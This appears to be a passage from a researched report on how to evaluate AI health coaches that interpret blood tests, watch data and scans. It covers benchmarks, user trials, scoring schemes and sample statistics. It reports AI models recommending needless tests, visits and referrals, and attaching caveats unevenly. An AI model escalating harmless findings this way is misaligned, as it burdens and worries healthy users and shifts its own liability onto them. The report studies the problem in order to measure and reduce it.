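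NOHARM's raters judged only medical harm to the patient and ignored financial cost. According to the paper, many wasteful actions were therefore rated uncertain, though a clearly inappropriate scan still counted as an error. This makes NOHARM a good test of whether a model overlooks something dangerous, but a weak test of whether it recommends too much care.

Its results could also mislead a developer. A prompt that asked for complete recommendations improved the general models' scores. The same prompt in user A's coach might lead it to recommend a thyroid antibody test, an ultrasound and a vitamin panel when he needs only one repeat blood test.

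### Sick patients and healthy users

Differences between the patients explain some of the conflict between these findings. In NOHARM's cases, a doctor who has examined or at least knows the patient has a clinical question. Doing nothing would risk severe harm in more than a third of these cases, so an incomplete answer is often dangerous. *Sense and Sensitivity* includes many people who could safely stay at home, so the models it tested had more chances to recommend too much care.

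The effect is large enough to reverse the conclusion about a single model. The next table applies GPT-5.5's error rates on CARE-Bench, measured without the extra instruction, to two groups of 1,000 people. The calculation assumes the rates are the same in both groups, which is unlikely to be exactly true.

| Per 1,000 people | If 80% need a professional | If 5% need one |
|---|---|---|
| Need care, but the model doesn't recommend it | 186 | 12 |
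| Don't need care, but the model recommends it | 86 | 409 |

In the first group, the model's main fault is recommending too little. In the second, it makes about 35 needless recommendations for each person it misses. Still, if one of the 12 missed people has a blood clot in the lung, missing it may well be worse than 35 needless appointments. For mildly abnormal results like user A's, a miss matters much less by comparison, because a short delay does little harm.

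A single answer can also err in both directions, as ChatGPT's analysis of Geoffrey Fowler's watch data did. Telling a model to be more cautious wouldn't fix this, because the model could add warnings and still leave out a useful test.

These studies make it fairly certain that current models can miss important care when someone is ill, especially when the danger isn't obvious, and that they often recommend a visit before they know enough to do so. There is also reasonable evidence that models suggest too much care for people who could stay at home, but the comparison with doctors used older models. It is much less certain how often a coach overreacts to a flagged result in someone who feels well. None of these studies gave a model a 50-marker panel or months of watch data from a healthy person, though other benchmarks do use personal health data.

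### What people do with the advice

People may still make poor decisions after reading good advice from a model. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use, such as a web search. Each person read invented medical scenarios, tried to work out what might be wrong and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

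| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right next step |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People using the models did no better than the control group at choosing the next step, and did worse at naming a relevant condition. These users often left out important details, and they couldn't tell the models' good suggestions from the bad ones mixed in with them. When two people described similar symptoms of a bleed around the brain, a model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

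The three models are now old, and a newer one that asks better questions might do much better. The participants were also acting out scenarios, so they couldn't report symptoms that the script left out or notice that they felt worse. Even so, the large gap between 94.9% and 34.5% suggests that testing a model on complete, tidy cases can greatly overstate how much it would help a real user.

Even doctors don't fully use a model's advice. Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study in which 101 US doctors wrote plans for NOHARM cases, some with help from GPT-5.4. The doctors did better with AI than without it, but they often left out GPT-5.4's good recommendations and still scored below many AI systems working alone. When they used the model, they sent it only 1.8 messages per case on average. If they had adopted everything it suggested, they would have scored higher than they did, and higher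 than GPT-5.4's own answers.

That result comes from a benchmark that rewards complete plans for patients with difficult problems. For a healthy person with a slightly abnormal result, adopting every suggestion could be the worst response. A user may be better off ignoring a needless referral but could die if he ignores advice to call an ambulance. Ranji argues in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* that the decisive test for such tools is how they perform in real-world triage, where he thinks human clinicians still do better.

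## How to test a coach before and after release

Most published tests of models that read personal health data check whether the model can calculate with the data. They provide little information about how often a coach sends someone to a doctor over a harmless finding, so a developer who wants to measure that will have to build much of the test.

### What existing benchmarks measure

Mirhosseini and Sefidgar (2026), in *How Well Do Benchmarks Evaluate LLMs' Use for Personal Health Informatics?*, reviewed eight benchmarks in which a model answers questions about a person's own data. They sorted 27,801 of the test questions by type, and 99.5% were requests for data analysis, such as finding yesterday's step count or checking whether sleep and activity rise together. Requests for advice, data quality checks and help with setting up tracking made up the other 0.5%.

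Every benchmark that outsiders can reuse on a new model scores a single reply, so a good conversation doesn't raise the model's score. One benchmark labelled questions that needed clarification "unanswerable". None tested whether a model notices a change in how the data are recorded, which ChatGPT failed to do when Geoffrey Fowler got new watches. Mirhosseini and Sefidgar didn't examine whether the benchmarks capture dangerous advice.

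Google's researchers have relied more on human judgement. Heydari, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent*, tested a research system on ten tasks, using more than 7,000 ratings and about 1,100 hours of work by experts and ordinary users. The tasks included writing code to analyse data, suggesting diagnoses from symptoms and holding a coaching conversation. None was designed to measure needless follow-up, though doctors may have marked down interpretations that encouraged it.

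RubricsTree, also from Google, is closer to a release test. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used 4,000 real user questions to write more than 100 yes-or-no checks, such as whether an answer mentions the user's high LDL. A language model picks the checks that fit each question and applies them. Its scores agreed well with those of six human raters (0.876, where 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement was only 0.291 for an earlier method, in which a model scored answers against broad principles.

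Zhang and colleagues also gave a coach bad data to see whether its scores would fall. With false readings, RubricsTree lowered the score 97% to 100% of the time, depending on the type of question. With missing data, it did so 67% to 89% of the time. The earlier method gave answers higher scores on average when data were missing, so a developer relying on it could have rewarded a coach for answering with less information.

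RubricsTree has no published score for needless follow-up, and its list of checks isn't public yet. Its instructions also favor more follow-up, because they tell the judging model to treat every answer as if it contains "a dangerous omission". The coach then adds whatever the judge flagged as missing, and removes a statement only if the judge flagged it as wrong or unsafe. This process raised scores on HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health conversations with scoring criteria written by doctors, by 19% to 66%. In user A's coach, the same process could easily add tests he doesn't need.

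HealthBench can penalise needless follow-up in individual conversations by deducting points for bad advice. CARE-Bench, by Hua and colleagues, scores unnecessary care, but its patients describe symptoms. Neither the review nor Google's two papers describe a separate score for needless follow-up after a healthy person's blood test, watch alert or scan.

### Building the test set

An evaluator can start with pairs of cases that differ only in the details that should change the advice.

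| Source | Harmless version | Serious version |
|---|---|---|
| Blood test | Haemoglobin slightly low, but stable for five years, with a known and harmless cause | The same haemoglobin, but well within the range six months ago |
| Watch | Resting pulse up 10 beats a minute since the day the user changed watches | The same rise on the same watch, with new breathlessness and a swollen calf |
| Scan | An 8 mm thyroid nodule at age 45, with normal lymph nodes | The same nodule, with abnormal lymph nodes |

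A coach that sends everyone to a doctor gets half of these cases right, and so does one that reassures everyone. Neither gets both cases in any pair right, so the evaluator should count the pairs in which both answers are correct as well as the individual correct answers.

Each pair also needs a version without the decisive detail, such as a scan report that doesn't mention lymph nodes. The coach should then ask for that detail. Another version could contain an error, such as a result in the wrong units or a blood test that belongs to the user's husband.

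The evaluator should write each case in both a calm and an anxious voice, with the same facts. User C might write "My scan shows a nodule. What should I do?" or "I haven't slept since I read this. Is it cancer?" If the anxious version also mentioned a lump she can feel, the added symptom would make different advice correct.

Testers should run each version at least five times, each time in a new conversation. With 200 pairs, two voices and five runs, that makes 4,000 conversations. A language model can play the user in these, while people read a sample. The test should use the finished product, with its instructions and connected records, because a few words in the instructions can change how often a model recommends care.

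Some test conversations should run for many messages. In one, the simulated user asks for an ultrasound, says a friend's cancer went unnoticed, offers to pay and threatens to switch apps, but gives no new facts about her own health, so the coach's advice should stay the same. In a matched conversation, she mentions in the sixth message that she can now feel a lump, and the advice should change. A coach trained only to resist pressure would fail the second conversation.

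The evaluator should keep part of the set secret. Otherwise a developer can tune the coach to the test, perhaps without meaning to.

### Who decides what the right answer is

Family doctors should make up much of the panel, because they see many healthy people with odd results. Specialists know the diseases better but may be used to sicker patients. RubricsTree drew its checks from a panel of nine that included only one doctor, and only one of its six raters was a doctor. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this may bias their results.

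Panel members should first judge each case independently, using only the information the coach had, and mark every next step they would accept. They can then discuss the case, but the evaluator should keep the original votes. If six of ten doctors would leave a finding alone and four would order a scan, a single "correct" answer would hide that split and penalise a coach for recommending the scan.

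One solution is to calculate the main error rates only from cases on which at least eight of the ten doctors agree, and to report the number of disputed cases. The evaluator can use the disputed cases to check whether the coach tells users that doctors disagree. Patients should also help decide how many false alarms are worth accepting to catch one more real case, since that isn't a purely medical judgement.

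"Serious" should mean that acting soon is likely to help the person. If it meant only that disease is present, finding an overdiagnosed cancer would count as a success, and leaving user C's nodule alone could count as a miss.

### Five scores

| Score | What the evaluator counts |
|---|---|
| Missed serious cases | Serious cases in which the coach recommends no professional care, or recommends it too late |
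| Needless escalation | Harmless cases in which the coach recommends a visit, test or scan that the panel considers unnecessary |
| Stability | How often two runs of the same case lead to the same next step |
| Unsupported claims | Causes, diagnoses or certainty that go beyond the data |
| Restating the next step | Users who can say in their own words what to do and by when |

Testers should also break down needless escalation by type, because an extra blood test is a much smaller burden than a CT scan. Stability is the share of pairs of runs in which the coach gives the same advice. If the coach advises user A to repeat his test in four of five runs and sends him to a specialist in the other, six of the ten pairs agree, so stability is 60%. Stability doesn't measure correctness, because a coach that gives the same wrong advice in every run also scores 100%.

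To check for unsupported claims, the evaluator can use the 16 yes-or-no questions that Zhu and colleagues wrote. One is whether an explanation treats missing data as a sign that nothing happened. Zhu's reviewers sometimes disagreed, so at least two people should score a sample, and the evaluator should publish how often they agree. If a model scores the rest, the evaluator should check its scores against the human ones and instruct it to look as hard for needless advice as for omissions.

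The last score requires testing with real people, including some with little medical knowledge and some who worry a lot about their health. User A passes if he says "repeat the blood test in about three months" and fails if he says "keep an eye on my thyroid". Satisfaction ratings can't replace this test. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) found no significant correlation between users' ratings of a chatbot and clinicians' ratings of the same conversations.

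The evaluator should report the five scores separately. In an average, clear wording and good stability could make up for missed cancers.

### Two coaches and 1,000 findings

Suppose healthy users bring a coach 1,000 findings, 20 of which are serious. Coach X escalates 95% of the serious findings and 60% of the harmless ones. Coach Y escalates 88% and 15%, respectively.

| Per 1,000 findings | Coach X | Coach Y |
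|---|---|---|
| Serious findings caught | 19 | 17.6 |
| Serious findings missed | 1 | 2.4 |
| Needless referrals | 588 | 147 |
| Share of referrals that are for something serious | 3% | 11% |

On average, X catches 1.4 more serious findings and makes 441 more needless referrals, or 315 for each extra finding. X is the better coach only if catching one more serious finding does more good than 315 needless referrals do harm.

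If each referral is a ten-minute call to a nurse, an extra catch takes about 53 hours of calls. That is reasonable if the catch is a blood clot in the lung, since finding it may save a life. It is much harder to justify for a slow-growing cancer that doctors could treat just as well a year later. If one needless referral in 20 leads to a scan, each extra catch also means about 16 scans, plus any follow-up they lead to. A developer could make a coach that escalates as readily as X for possible clots and as sparingly as Y for thyroid nodules.

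The answer also depends on who uses the coach:

| Serious findings per 1,000 | Needless referrals for each extra catch by X |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 3,200 |
| 20 | 315 |
| 200 | 26 |

X might suit people who already have symptoms, while Y suits most healthy subscribers. A test set needs a much higher share of serious cases than real life, or it will have too few to measure how often a coach misses them. Because that mix is unrepresentative, the evaluator should apply the error rates from the test set to the mix of findings that real users bring.

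### How much a perfect score proves

Suppose a coach handles 300 serious cases without a miss. If its true miss rate were 1%, the chance of such a clean run would be

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$$

If a coach misses nothing in 300 test cases, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is about 1%. A 1% miss rate would still mean 10,000 misses among a million serious findings. In general, zero misses in $n$ cases gives an upper limit of about $3/n$, so getting the limit down to 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases. Running the same 300 cases ten times doesn't count as 3,000, because it mostly measures how consistently the coach answers. The limit also applies only to cases like those in the test.

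Small test sets can also produce the wrong ranking of two coaches. With only 20 serious cases, Y would match or beat X about 30% of the time by luck. Reliably distinguishing 95% from 88% takes roughly 250 serious cases for each coach.

### Validation layers

A coach may avoid some false alarms without missing more disease if it gathers more information before alerting the user. A validation layer is software that checks another system's alerts before they reach the user. *Project Hermes* (Chakraborty, 2026) tested one on a 34-year-old woman with migraines. A simple rule raised an alert when her Fitbit showed low heart-rate variability or poor sleep, or when she reported high stress. Hermes then used a language model to ask her up to five questions and recalculated the chance of a migraine after each answer.

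One morning the estimate started at 45%. She had no visual disturbances, which lowered it to 29%. Light was bothering her, which raised it to 57%, and a mild throbbing in her left temple raised it to 84%. That passed the 70% threshold, so Hermes warned her. The migraine fully set in about an hour and 40 minutes later.

| Over 60 days, with 18 migraines | False alarms | Migraines missed |
|---|---|---|
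| The rule alone | 29 | 0 |
| A stricter rule, with no questions | 4 | 6 |
| The same five questions every time | 9 | 3 |
| Hermes | 2 | 2 |

The fixed questions removed most of the false alarms, so a developer could start with those. But the study had only one participant, and some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. It describes a fall in false positives from 61.7% to 12.5% as a "34% reduction", and it reports 16 alerts in total but also 16 correct alerts and two false ones. Asking the participant whether her head hurts is also closer to confirming a migraine than to predicting one.

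The method works best for conditions that people can feel. User B can't tell whether his irregular pulse is atrial fibrillation, so his equivalent of a validation layer is the ECG on his watch. User C can't feel an 8 mm nodule, and more checking wouldn't protect C from overdiagnosis.

Hermes also treats a false alarm as worse than a missed migraine, weighting them 5 and 3. If a miss were weighted 100 times as heavily as a false alarm, the same formula would put the alert threshold at about 1%, and the layer would hold back very little. Chakraborty sensibly excludes conditions that need immediate care. One of the two missed migraines came on overnight, after the woman had fallen asleep with questions unanswered. A coach should never hold back a dangerous result while it waits for a reply.

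### A randomised trial after release

Tests before release show what a coach advises, but finding out whether it leaves users better off requires a randomised trial. OpenAI first offered its health feature to people on a waiting list, and a company that does this could choose at random who gets access first. The rest of the list would see their results in the same app without the coach's interpretation, and would still get a call about any dangerous value.

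| Outcome | What to record |
|---|---|
| Visits | Routine, urgent and emergency visits, counted separately |
| Tests and procedures | Repeat blood tests, scans, biopsies and operations |
| Diagnoses | The disease, its stage and any treatment |
| Anxiety | A standard questionnaire at the start, after an abnormal result and after a year |
| Health | Quality of life, complications, serious disease found late, and deaths |

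More diagnoses alone wouldn't count as a success, because some could be overdiagnosis. Researchers should count visits and tests from medical records or insurance claims rather than surveys, because people who answer surveys may differ from those who don't. They should also analyse all participants in their assigned groups, including people who never open the coach.

A trial would need about 35,000 people in each group to detect a fall in serious events from 1% to 0.8%. That is a large trial for a university but a small one for a company with hundreds of millions of users.

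No published trial appears to have measured all of this in healthy people who use a coach to interpret their own results. One of the closest took place at a public hospital in Sichuan, China, in June 2025. Chen, Li and colleagues (*Directional AI Advice*, 2026) offered a chatbot to randomly selected patients after they booked an appointment, and compared 11,666 visits.

Only 17% of people offered the chatbot used it, but the offer raised the share of visits with a diagnostic test by 2.7 percentage points, from about 23%. Prescriptions fell by 4.6 points, from about 87%. Among people who used the chatbot because of the offer, testing rose by an estimated 16 points.

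This may be because, in the conversations, the chatbot recommended tests without any caution 94.5% of the times it mentioned them, but attached warnings to most mentions of medicines. Chen and colleagues sent the patients' opening messages to six other models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and all six recommended tests just as freely (92% to 99%). The researchers think this happens because developers fear liability, since a bad drug recommendation can lead to a lawsuit while a needless test costs the developer nothing.

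This is good evidence that a chatbot's advice can change what doctors order, but it doesn't show whether the extra tests were needed. Some of the missing prescriptions may also have been useful. The patients differ from user A because they had already booked a hospital visit.

A trial run in an app can lose participants quickly. Tan and colleagues randomised 5,960 people in the Google Health app, but their main analysis covered 802, and they received only 95 follow-up responses two weeks later. People who used a chatbot built to prepare them for an appointment felt better prepared than those who used a basic one (74% against 57%). However, both groups had a chatbot, and the trial didn't count tests or diagnoses.

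Comparing people who chose to use a product with people who didn't is easier but much less reliable. *Healthcare Utilization, Chronic Condition Management, and Workplace Functioning* (2026) reports that, among people with chronic conditions, 9.5% of active users of Ash, a mental health AI, had made repeat urgent care visits, compared with 23.3% of non-users. Ash may have helped, or people who were already coping better may have been more likely to keep using it.

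The company will probably replace the coach's model before a year-long trial ends, so it should run the pre-release test on the version in the trial and again on every major update. If the trial version escalated 15% of harmless findings and a new version escalates 40%, the trial's results no longer apply to the product people are using.
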